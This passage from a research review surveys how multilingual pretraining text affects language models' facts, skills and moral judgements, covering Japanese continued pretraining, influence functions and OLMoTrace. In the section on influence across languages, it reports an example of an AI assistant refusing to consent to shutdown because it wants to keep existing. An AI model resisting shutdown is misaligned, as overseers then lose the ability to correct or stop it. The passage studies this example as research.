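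A famous subject also has more connections to the rest of what a model knows. English text mentions Einstein with physics, Princeton and Nobel prizes, and the Persian text still contained the words for those things after the researchers removed Einstein. A model could use those words to work out whom the Persian spelling of his name refers to. Neltis has one invented attribute and no history, so a model has much less information to help it work out what the Arabic spelling refers to.

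The two experiments also differed in the order of training. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on both languages from the start, so it could build two separate stores of knowledge. Oji and colleagues added Persian to a network that already had a large store of English knowledge, and reusing parts of it may have been the easiest way to learn Persian. Neither experiment tested both orders with the same facts, so this explanation is a guess.

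Finally, the scores measure different things. The equivalence score divides the value of a foreign document by the value of a native one. The Persian score counts how many facts the model gets right, regardless of how many English documents it needed. Worldwide subjects typically appeared over five times as often in the English text as in the Persian text, so a score per mention would make the Persian result look much weaker. A model with no Persian training also gets 27.5% on the Persian score, whereas the equivalence score has a floor of zero because it measures gains from additional documents.

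### Changes to English from a second language

A second language can also change how a model relates English concepts to each other, without passing on any particular fact. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) looked for such changes in 40 small models of identical design, each with 310 million weights. Some learned only English, and others learned English with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

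The researchers chose 50 contrasts, such as duty against freedom and white against red, and measured where 1,000 English concepts fall between the two ends. In one model "wedding dress" might lie closer to white, and in another closer to red. Two networks can store the same relationships in different coordinates, so they first rotated each model's representations until 3,000 other common words matched as closely as possible. They then calculated the average difference in the concepts' positions between a bilingual model and an English-only one, and subtracted the average difference between English-only models that started from different random weights.

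The result was above zero for all eight languages. It stayed above zero when both models had seen the same amount of English, when they had trained for the same number of steps, and when their English documents didn't overlap. The differences were largest in the middle layers, which other research has found languages share most.

However, the effect is small. Two English-only models already differed by about 2.26 because of ordinary variation between training runs. With the amount of English matched and no documents in common, a second language typically added 0.18, or about 8%. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition. They also compared all eight languages with the same few English-only models, so the results aren't independent of each other.

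The effect isn't specific to culture or values either. The main set of concepts, which includes religion, family and law, shifted by 0.39 on average, while a hundred words for physical things, including parts of the body, shifted by 0.48. The experiment didn't test what the models write, so it provides no evidence that expressed values change, but it does give a reason to look for changes in English answers after training on another language.

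### What small models leave open

The largest model in these experiments has seven billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens in two languages. Frontier models train on far more text in many languages, and a language such as Spanish might help connect English to others. Facts also recur much more often in that text, which, based on the Persian results, should help well-known facts transfer between languages. It would help less with facts about a local politician mentioned in only a few hundred documents.

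It is unclear whether model size itself helps. The larger model did no better than the smaller one between the two copies of English, but *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models lost less of their reasoning ability when they switched languages. A method for solving equations may transfer between languages more easily than a name, because a model can be trained on many different examples of the method.

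The experiments also tested models before any post-training and without letting them reason. A frontier assistant can reason in a different language from the question's, so it could answer correctly in both languages even if it stored its knowledge separately for each, as the small models did. This may partly explain why recent models lose relatively little accuracy on *ECLeKTic* when the language changes.

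## Comparing models trained on more or less text in one language

Researchers can rarely afford to train a large model to test one idea, but they can compare existing large models trained on different amounts of text in one language. Most of these comparisons use Japanese, because companies and universities in Japan have released many models and often publish how much Japanese text they used. Some of these models were trained on Japanese text from the start, while others began as mostly English models and learned most of their Japanese through continued pretraining.

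### Scores that rise with Japanese training

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. The study used models without post-training where this made the effect of the pretraining text clearer. Three of the Japanese tests are translations of English ones, and models that did well on the originals usually did well on the translations, with correlations of 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming. The pattern was different for JEMHopQA and NIILC, two quizzes based on Japanese Wikipedia that include questions about Japanese history, geography and society. NIILC scores correlated negatively with most of the English tests. Scores for translating from English into Japanese had almost no correlation with the English tests.

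Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first score draws about equally on nearly every test, so it measures general ability. It accounts for 65% of the variation. The second accounts for 15% and depends mainly on the two quizzes and on translation into Japanese. The researchers estimated the computation used to train each model on a language by multiplying its number of weights by the number of training tokens in that language. The general ability score correlated strongly with the logarithm of English computation (0.92). The second score correlated with Japanese computation (0.78) but only weakly with English computation (0.16).

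The 0.16 correlation is less informative than it looks, because principal component analysis makes the combined scores uncorrelated with each other. Anything that correlates at 0.92 with the first score can correlate at no more than about 0.4 with the second. The NIILC scores are better evidence that English text teaches a model little about Japan. Many of the 35 models are also closely related, since several started from the same English model, but the results were similar for the 20 models trained from scratch.

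Saito and colleagues conclude that there is no strong reason to use Japanese text to improve arithmetic, programming or academic knowledge, but their correlations don't quite support this. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, the correlation between the two scores would be 1, and more Japanese text might still close the gap. Takase and Honda found such a gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 79% of a set of mathematics problems in English and 53% of the same problems in Japanese.

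### The same model before and after

Continued pretraining allows a more direct comparison, because the two models have the same starting knowledge and nearly the same design. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, trained three sizes of Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, 90% of them Japanese, and called the resulting models Swallow. The table shows the smallest and largest models. Higher is better in every row, but the units differ between rows.

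| Test | Llama 2 7B | Swallow 7B | Llama 2 70B | Swallow 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz about Japan (NIILC) | 34.1 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 69.6 |
| Reading comprehension in Japanese | 79.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Arithmetic in Japanese | 7.6 | 12.4 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Translation into Japanese | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| Translation into English | 17.4 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Trivia in English | 62.7 | 48.4 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
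| Arithmetic in English | 14.1 | 11.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 |

On the quiz about Japan, the smallest Swallow model, which was trained on more Japanese text, beat an original Llama 2 model that had ten times as many weights but was trained mostly on English. Average scores in Japanese rose fastest over the first 20 billion tokens and were still rising at 100 billion.

Arithmetic in Japanese also improved, perhaps mainly because the Japanese text helped the models use in Japanese what they could already do in English. The Japanese problems are translations of English ones, and after the extra training each Swallow model did about equally well in both languages. The middle-sized model, for example, scored 20.4 in each. The models may therefore have learned little arithmetic from the Japanese text, which would fit the idea that arithmetic skill doesn't depend on it.

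The extra training made Swallow worse at English trivia and at translating into English. In a separate experiment, Fujii and colleagues added 22 million pairs of translated sentences to the training text. The pairs improved translation in both directions but had no consistent effect on any other task, so parallel text again did little to transfer knowledge between languages.

### Newer models, including some that got worse

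Takase and Honda made similar comparisons with newer models in 2026. Each indented model in the table started from the nearest unindented model above it. "Instruct" marks a post-trained assistant, and all the indented models also had post-training.

| Model | Arithmetic, English | Arithmetic, Japanese | NIILC quiz | JAQKET quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.8 | 53.2 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
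| – Llama 3.1 Swallow | 76.8 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| – bakeneko | 94.4 | 84.0 | 32.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 87.2 | 76.0 | 26.8 | 49.9 |
| – ABEJA | 90.8 | 32.8 | 42.5 | 70.5 |
| – ELYZA | 61.6 | 69.2 | 36.2 | 61.7 |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B Instruct | 76.0 | 60.4 | 52.0 | 68.2 |

Sarashina 2.2 has only three billion weights, but its developers trained it on a large amount of Japanese text. It did better than the original Qwen 2.5 models, which are ten times larger, on both quizzes about Japan, but much worse on arithmetic in Japanese.

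Continued pretraining sometimes lowered scores in the language it was meant to improve. ABEJA's score on arithmetic problems in Japanese fell from 76.0% to 32.8%, although its quiz scores rose. It still solved 90.8% of the problems in English, so it could still do arithmetic, and the cause may be its post-training or the way it writes answers in Japanese. ELYZA lost about seven points in Japanese arithmetic and 26 in English.

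Post-training alone can also change these scores a lot. The ordinary assistant version of Qwen 2.5 scored 8.6 points lower on NIILC than the version without post-training. ELYZA started from the assistant version and gained 9.4 points on NIILC, which only brought it back to about the score of the version without post-training. But it gained almost 12 points on JAQKET, so the extra Japanese text probably taught it something.

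Takase and Honda also compared scores with computation, using models of several sizes. Scores for mathematics and academic questions in Japanese followed the logarithm of total computation. Scores on tests about Japan followed the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text, so each doubling of that computation added about the same number of points. Models with continued pretraining were on roughly the same line as those trained on Japanese from the start, so Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining does not reduce the computation needed to teach a model about Japan.

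The amount of computation used to train on Japanese text accounts for only 57% of the variation in those scores. This figure also relies on rough estimates of how much Japanese text the models were trained on. Takase and Honda describe the tests as measuring cultural understanding, but the two quizzes test factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence about values.

### Differences other than the amount of text

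Further training on Japanese text can raise or lower a model's score on the same test, depending on the base model. Swallow 7B did better at Japanese arithmetic than its base model, Llama 2 7B, but Nekomata 7B scored 12.4%, down from 21.6% for its base model, Qwen 7B. Qwen 7B was far better at arithmetic than Llama 2 7B, so its score had more room to fall. Swallow and Nekomata both improved greatly over their base models on NIILC, a Japanese question-answering test.

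The quality of the Japanese text matters too. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on each of three Japanese corpora. The model's NIILC score rose from 42 to 56, 60 or 64, depending on the corpus. Its score on Japanese arithmetic fell slightly with one corpus and rose by five to eight points with the others. Their own corpus, which they had filtered with rules written for Japanese, gave the best results on both tests. One rule removed pages with too few hiragana, the characters that Japanese uses for most grammatical words and endings.

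Another problem is that tests can overlap with training text. The NIILC questions are based on Japanese Wikipedia, and Swallow's training text included about 1.6 billion tokens from it. The model still learned the answers from Japanese text, but its NIILC score may overstate how much it knows about Japan beyond what is in Wikipedia.

Swallow was also trained on 100 billion more tokens than Llama 2. Strictly, it should be compared with a copy of Llama 2 trained on the same number of extra English tokens. This hardly matters for the quiz about Japan, since even the largest Llama 2 did worse than the smallest Swallow, but it could matter for smaller gains such as those in reading comprehension.

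### Korean text from different sources

An early experiment with Korean held most of these things constant. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes HyperCLOVA, a family of models that the Korean company Naver built from mostly Korean text. It reports that GPT-3's training text was less than 0.02% Korean by character count. For *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022), Shin, Lee and colleagues trained separate HyperCLOVA models on different parts of Naver's text. In the comparisons between sources, every model had 1.3 billion weights and the same vocabulary, and nearly all trained for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller corpora. The researchers tested in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing its weights.

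The source of the text often mattered more than the amount. Models trained on 27 billion tokens of either blogs or comment threads correctly classified about 80% of film reviews as positive or negative. Models trained on the same amount of news or forum posts got about 50% right, no better than guessing. A model trained on 5.9 billion tokens from a mixture of writing and speech answered 30% of reading comprehension questions exactly right, while one trained on 12 times as much news got almost none exactly right.

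Combining sources sometimes helped a lot. On the same reading questions, a model trained on a question-and-answer site scored 5% and one trained on encyclopedias scored 1%, but a model trained on both scored 42%. A model trained on forum posts and news scored only 9%, despite having five times as much text. Among single sources, the question-and-answer site gave the best translation from Korean into English. About 2.5% of its posts are Korean speakers' questions about English, which often include the same sentence in both languages.

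The differences were much smaller when Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task. The weaker models had therefore learned more Korean than their scores on tests with examples in the prompt suggested. Many of the Japanese comparisons use the same kind of prompt, so a low score there could also come from the type of Japanese text a model learned from.

### Interference between languages

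Adding text in one language can make a model worse in another, as Swallow's English scores show. When developers add languages to a network of fixed size, its performance in each language may fall, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of a study with 774 training experiments. They looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. For models trained on equal amounts of each language, they found:

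loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens per language. L is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its corpus became. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments.

If the number of languages, K, goes from 10 to 40, the part of the loss that depends on model size grows by about 16%, because more languages share the same weights. The part that depends on data shrinks by about 5%, because training on one language slightly improves performance in others. To keep the original loss in every language, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. For example, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens in each of 10 languages would need 2.8 billion weights and about 68 billion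 tokens in each of 40 languages. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

The effect of adding a second language to the training text depends on which language it is. Longpre and colleagues also scored pairs of languages by how efficiently a model trained on equal parts of both learned one of them. A score of zero means the other language made no difference. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a second language usually did some harm, but less if it used the same script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

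Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found less interference. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on varying shares of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the models did worse in the other languages once English took up more than about 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, the models did no worse in those languages, even with English at 60%. Much of the harm that people blame on English may therefore come from having less text in the other languages.

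They also raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping the amount of English fixed. In the natural mixture, where the added languages have very little text, the English loss didn't change. In a more even mixture, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. This is compatible with the formula from Longpre and colleagues, which assumes that every language gets an equal share.

The order in which Foroutan and colleagues introduced the languages made almost no difference to the final loss in languages other than English. This is some evidence against the idea that learning English first helps knowledge pass to other languages, but loss measures prediction of text in general and might not reflect a change in knowledge of a few facts. Low loss also didn't guarantee good task performance in Shin and colleagues' study, where the forum model ranked second among the single-source models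 at predicting Korean text from all the sources but failed most of the tasks.

Longpre and colleagues' experiments also help explain a disagreement about cost. Fujii and colleagues concluded that continued pretraining saves money, because Swallow beat Japanese models trained from scratch by 8 to 17 points on average. Longpre and colleagues found that a two-billion-weight model adapted from a multilingual one stayed ahead of a model trained from scratch until both had processed between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Swallow's 100 billion tokens are below that range. Swallow's average score also includes tasks such as arithmetic, where its earlier training in English helps, whereas Takase and Honda's conclusion is about knowledge of Japan.

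### Skills in different languages

Arithmetic and programming scores depend less on Japanese text than knowledge of Japan does, but a model may still be less skilful in some languages than in others. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill Issue* by having models play six simple games against themselves, including noughts and crosses and a small version of poker. The two copies of a model played in different languages, with the same rules, boards and cards. Three open-weight models with three to four billion weights played over half a million games in eight languages. Each language's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games.

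In all three models, English was the strongest language on average, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. The gap between a model's best and worst language averaged 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was largest in a game about dividing up troops and smallest in poker.

Some of the weaker play came from models failing to use skills they had. In Nim, a game with a known winning strategy, the strategy appeared much less often in two of the models' reasoning in Arabic and Hebrew. When it did appear, the reasoning had usually switched to Latin letters partway through. Gemma 4 played noughts and crosses badly in German, scoring −0.22. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, it scored +0.20, close to the +0.25 it got entirely in English. In poker, reasoning in a stronger language helped less.

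Cheng and colleagues used the amount of web text in each language as a stand-in for the models' training text, which is secret. Models did better in languages with more web text. The correlation within each model averaged 0.79, though eight languages are few for such an estimate. Every model did better in Malay than in Hebrew even though Malay has less web text, perhaps because Malay uses Latin letters. Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 did almost as well in Chinese as in English, but Gemma 4 did not. An unusually large share of Qwen 3's training text is Chinese, which is a likely reason for its result. Gaps between languages may be smaller in larger models.

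### Reasoning and moral judgement after Japanese pretraining

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried to make two versions of Qwen 3 8B reason in Japanese instead of English: the original and a Swallow version with continued pretraining on Japanese. Jinnai first trained both on examples of reasoning in Japanese, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for reasoning in Japanese, using the right format and answering correctly.

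The Swallow version reasoned in Japanese every time after a few hundred steps. After 4,000 steps, the original used Japanese in only 6 of 192 samples, all for tasks that explicitly requested it, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. Jinnai concludes that continued pretraining on Japanese was necessary, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. However, the Swallow version had also received its own post-training in following instructions and reasoning, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference.

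Other evidence suggests that later training can't easily replace pretraining text. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that divide each layer into many small parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the last layers, Hebrew and Japanese tokens went to a much narrower set of experts than English ones. Continued pretraining on a more balanced mixture largely corrected this in Japanese and led the two languages to share more experts. Training on example replies alone left most of the imbalance in the deepest layers. Scores on language tests also improved, but this doesn't prove that the change in experts caused it.

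Jinnai's tests of moral judgement come closer to measuring values than any of the quizzes about Japan. On a test of nearly 4,000 everyday situations in Japan, the original Qwen 3 judged 70.8% correctly and the Swallow version 88.3%. On scenarios translated from a dataset collected from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, the scores were much closer, at 72.9% and 75.9%. Better reading of Japanese alone should have produced similar gains on both tests, so the Swallow version seems to have learned something specific about what people in Japan consider wrong. Its post-training may also have contributed, as may the test itself, which has been public since 2023 and could be in its training text.

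Reasoning in Japanese brought no further gain. After the reinforcement learning, the Swallow version's scores fell to 86.7% on the Japanese scenarios and 72.2% on the translated ones. Jinnai suspects that so much training on mathematics and programming made the model forget some of its social and cultural judgement.

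## Tracing a model's outputs back to training documents

Comparing two models can show that extra Japanese text changed the answers, but not which documents changed them. Researchers who have the training text can start from a single answer and look for the documents that influenced it. One method finds documents that share wording with the answer. Another estimates how much each document raised or lowered the answer's probability.

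### Matching the wording of an answer

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an OLMo model's answer with all the text the model learned from, including the post-training data. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training text. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and if one lies inside another, only the longer one counts.
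2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens, so long or unusual stretches get the lowest values. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, starting with the lowest values.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
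5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words.

With an infini-gram index, this takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model's short biography of Celine Dion, which contains phrases that match training documents. The phrase "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" almost certainly comes from text about the singer, but "performing at a young age and gained" could come from a biography of any performer. In OLMoTrace's results for 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

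Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that even a relevant document may not have caused the answer. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of documents, and the tool picks out the few whose wording matches. If the developers had removed those few before training, the model would probably have given the same answer. A common phrase may not come from any particular document, because a model that has learned the language can produce it on its own.

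OLMoTrace can also miss the true source when its wording differs from the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Translation changes nearly every word, so OLMoTrace has almost no chance of finding an English source for an answer in Russian.

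### Estimating the influence of a document

Nobody can retrain a large model without each document in turn, so researchers estimate what would happen with influence functions, a method from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method up to models with as many as 52 billion weights. The basic formula is:

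influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights at the end of training.
- f(θ) is the quantity to explain, here the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer. ∇f(θ) is a list of how fast f rises or falls as each weight increases. The ᵀ turns the list on its side so that it can multiply the rest of the formula.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z, and ∇L(z, θ) is a list of how fast that loss rises or falls as each weight increases.
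- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss on all the training text curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that would make the model much worse at predicting other documents and enlarges those that would hardly affect them.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model had only one weight, and increasing it raised f at a rate of 2 and lowered the loss on the document at a rate of 3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1, which is positive, so the document makes the answer more likely. In a corpus of N documents, removing this one would lower f by about 1/N, and adding a second copy would raise it by the same amount.

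For a real model, H would have an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues treated the layers as independent and included only some of the weights in each layer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that even with such shortcuts, scoring a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Both teams therefore scored only a sample of documents and may have missed the most influential ones.

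The formula also describes a small adjustment to a finished model rather than training without the document from the start, so it could miss a document's role in helping the model form a concept early in training. Still, influence is closer to causation than shared wording is. Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores by using them to choose documents to remove from a model's fine-tuning text, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

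### Early evidence of influence across languages

Influence functions don't require shared wording, so they can detect a source in another language. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried this with two English examples. One was a simple factual sentence about water. In the other, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to keep existing and learning.

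In a small model with 810 million weights, the passages that most influenced the shutdown answer only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". In the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages had a theme similar to the answer's. One came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another was about a man trying to survive in a desert.

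The researchers then translated both examples into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the ten most influential English passages affected the translations. The passages had almost no effect in the smallest model, but the effect grew with each of three larger models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights.

The experiments with planted facts, in models of up to seven billion weights, left it unclear whether knowledge crosses between languages more easily in larger models. This result suggests that it does, but from only two examples. The shutdown example also concerns values, because it suggests that English stories can affect an attitude a model expresses in Korean. However, Grosse and colleagues didn't compare the English passages with Korean ones, which may have had more influence.

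Another of their results may help explain why parallel text often does so little to connect languages. When a model translated from English into Chinese, the most influential passages mostly gave the English first. Reversing the order greatly reduced their influence, in one example from 0.116 to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for a passage in Chinese alone. A model may therefore need to see a pair of sentences in both orders to learn the link in both directions.

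Ruis and colleagues compared the sources of facts with the sources of mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored how much each of five million documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. With the smaller model, for 55% of the factual questions, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which was given harder questions. The answer was often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

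For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The influential documents instead tended to show how to solve the same kind of problem, for example with code that calculates the slope of a line. A document that influenced the model's answer to one question about slopes usually had a similar influence on its answers to the others. This may be why Japanese text matters much more for quizzes about Japan than for arithmetic.

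Neither study covered the effects of post-training, and both used models that are now old.

### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used document counts to explain what a model writes about different cultures. They gave OLMo-7B unfinished English sentences about people from 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each culture, they collected 300 endings about food and 300 about clothing. Another model then extracted 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 items of clothing from all the endings.

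Their method, MEMOED, then searches Dolma for documents that link an item to a culture. A document counts if it names the culture and the item within 2,048 tokens of each other and mentions that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it mentions the culture between half as often and equally often, it counts only when the two names are at most two sentences apart. For each culture for which the model produced the item, the method calculates:

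contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents containing the item

z = (contribution score − average score across those cultures) / standard deviation of the scores

An item counts as memorized for a culture if its z-score for that culture is at least 2.6. Biryani meets this threshold for India, while roast turkey doesn't meet it for any culture. The z-score is unreliable when the model produced an item for five cultures or fewer, so such an item counts as memorized for the culture with the highest score, as long as that score is above 1/110.

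Li and colleagues describe three other kinds of association. A diffuse association is an item that the model produces for at least half of the cultures. In cross-culture generalization, the model memorizes an item for one culture and produces it for another. In weak association generalization, the model produces a broader term related to a memorized item, or a variation on a diffuse association.

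| Association | Example | Share of distinct foods | Share of distinct clothing | Average share of food responses | Average share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Kimono for Japan | 46% | 26% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | T-shirt for most cultures | 4% | 11% | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture generalization | Kimono for South Korea | no separate share | no separate share | 11% | 4% |
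| Weak association, from memorized items | Robe, from kimono | 31% | 32% | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A further 8% of the foods and a third of the clothing were variations on diffuse items, such as "black t-shirt".

The figures of 46% and 26% count each distinct item once, however often the model produced it, so they overstate how common memorized items were in its answers. Memorized items appeared in only about one food response in 25 and one clothing response in 130, because the model mostly wrote "chicken", "rice" or "jeans" whatever the culture. The share also varied widely between cultures. Memorized foods made up 42% of responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad and Tobago.

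The model memorized more items for cultures that appear in more pretraining documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. When a culture had many documents about a topic, the model also generated that culture's memorized items for other cultures more often (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Nearly all the diffuse clothing items were at least a thousand times as frequent in the corpus as the memorized ones, which may be why the model generated them instead.

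The z-score rule can exclude items that the corpus ties closely to one culture. If every document that links an item to a culture links it to the same one, the item's z-score for that culture is √(n − 1), where n is the number of cultures for which the model produced the item. With seven cultures the score is 2.45, which is too low, so an item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorized. With 14 cultures, an item tied equally to two of them also scores 2.45 for each and does not count as memorized for either.

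The rule therefore works poorly for traditions that several cultures share. Hijab counts as memorized for Iran, so the model's use of it for Saudi Arabia counts as borrowing from Iran. Similarly, the model's use of biryani for Pakistan counts as borrowing from India. A more lenient threshold of 2 left the correlations with document counts almost unchanged, so the main pattern doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

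Li and colleagues also asked 257 people born in eight of the cultures whether items were typical of their culture. Their answers agreed fairly well with MEMOED's results for clothing (0.85 out of 1) and less well for food (0.67). Some disagreements came from items that people use but don't consider traditional, such as business suits in Japan.

As with other counts, a high contribution score doesn't prove that the documents caused the answer. All the prompts and nearly all the text in Dolma were in English. The study is good evidence that English writing about a culture shapes English answers about it, but it can't show whether the model would mention different foods if asked in Japanese or Spanish.

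### Moral dilemmas in six languages

Farid and colleagues gave moral dilemmas in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi to 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to reason step by step in the prompt's language and then choose an answer, usually whether an action was acceptable. Two of the four sets of dilemmas were written in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers had these three machine-translated. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas per language, with answers chosen by majority vote among speakers of that language.

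A model can also give conflicting answers to the same dilemma when it is translated. In one example, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this explanation as reasonable in English, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, but rejected it in Arabic, giving the reason that the trainer could no longer train effectively.

The UniMoral scores below are weighted F1, averaged over the models. They range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed and wrongly given answers for each option.

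| Language | Score on native dilemmas |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

English also came first on every set of dilemmas that originated in English. On the Chinese set, Russian came first with 0.51, closely followed by English, Chinese and Spanish. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the labels fully explains English's advantage.

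If two answers are equally common, tossing a coin scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0.33, so the Hindi score of 0.32 more likely means that many models failed at the task than that they applied a different morality. They may have given one answer nearly every time, or replied in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, as happened in Hindi with the question about the trainer. On the Chinese dilemmas, even the best-scoring language did barely better than a coin toss, so those results are weak evidence about whether Chinese labels favour answers in Chinese.

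Part of the gap on UniMoral may also come from the people who labelled the dilemmas. Farid and colleagues found that the models' choices differed between English, Spanish and Russian in only 9 to 13% of cases, which seems too little to explain the 18-point gap between English and Russian. The models may have given much the same answers in both languages, and those answers may have matched English speakers' judgements more often than Russian speakers'.

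### Similar reasoning in most languages

To compare the reasoning behind the answers, Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score the explanations written by Qwen 3.5 27B, the best model overall, for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, came first in five languages, with 38 to 56% of the total. The exception was Hindi, where deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, came first with 38%. The explanations went through similar stages in every language, typically starting by identifying the problem and then applying an ethical principle.

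Some of this similarity was built into the prompts. One of the English sets, ETHICS, has separate parts for utilitarianism, deontology, justice, virtue and common sense, and the prompts specified which standard to apply. For example, the Hindi prompt for the utilitarian part cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. A model that follows the same instructions in six languages will produce similar reasoning in all of them, whatever its training text contains.

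The result for Hindi is also less certain than the others. An expert checked 20 explanations in English and 20 in Hindi, and the average error in the framework scores was 0.07 in English but 0.14 in Hindi.

Finally, the researchers tested whether moral vocabulary in a dilemma predicted the models' decisions. Across almost 265,000 decisions on translated dilemmas, words associated with care made models more likely to accept an action in four of the six languages. In a separate analysis of UniMoral, they tested whether the values human participants had reported in a questionnaire predicted the models' choices. How much participants valued care wasn't a significant predictor in any language. This suggests that the models weren't adapting to each community's values, but with only 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

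### Documents that match the moral reasoning

Farid and colleagues then used the OLMoTrace method to compare answers from OLMo 2 32B, one of the 13 models, with its training text. They traced 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese dilemmas, and 970 answers to UniMoral, 194 in each of the other five languages.

They report that about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers belonged to stretches that matched training text, with similarly low figures in other languages, and conclude that the model mostly abstracts from its training text instead of reproducing it. But the low figure may largely reflect the method's settings. OLMoTrace keeps at most one stretch for every 20 tokens, or 20 stretches in a 400-token answer. Each stretch starts at a different token, so 20 stretches would cover at least 20 tokens, or 5% of the answer, and far more if most are several words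 long. An overlap of 3.1% is possible only if the tool returned fewer stretches than its limit, or if the figure counts stretches per token instead of matched tokens.

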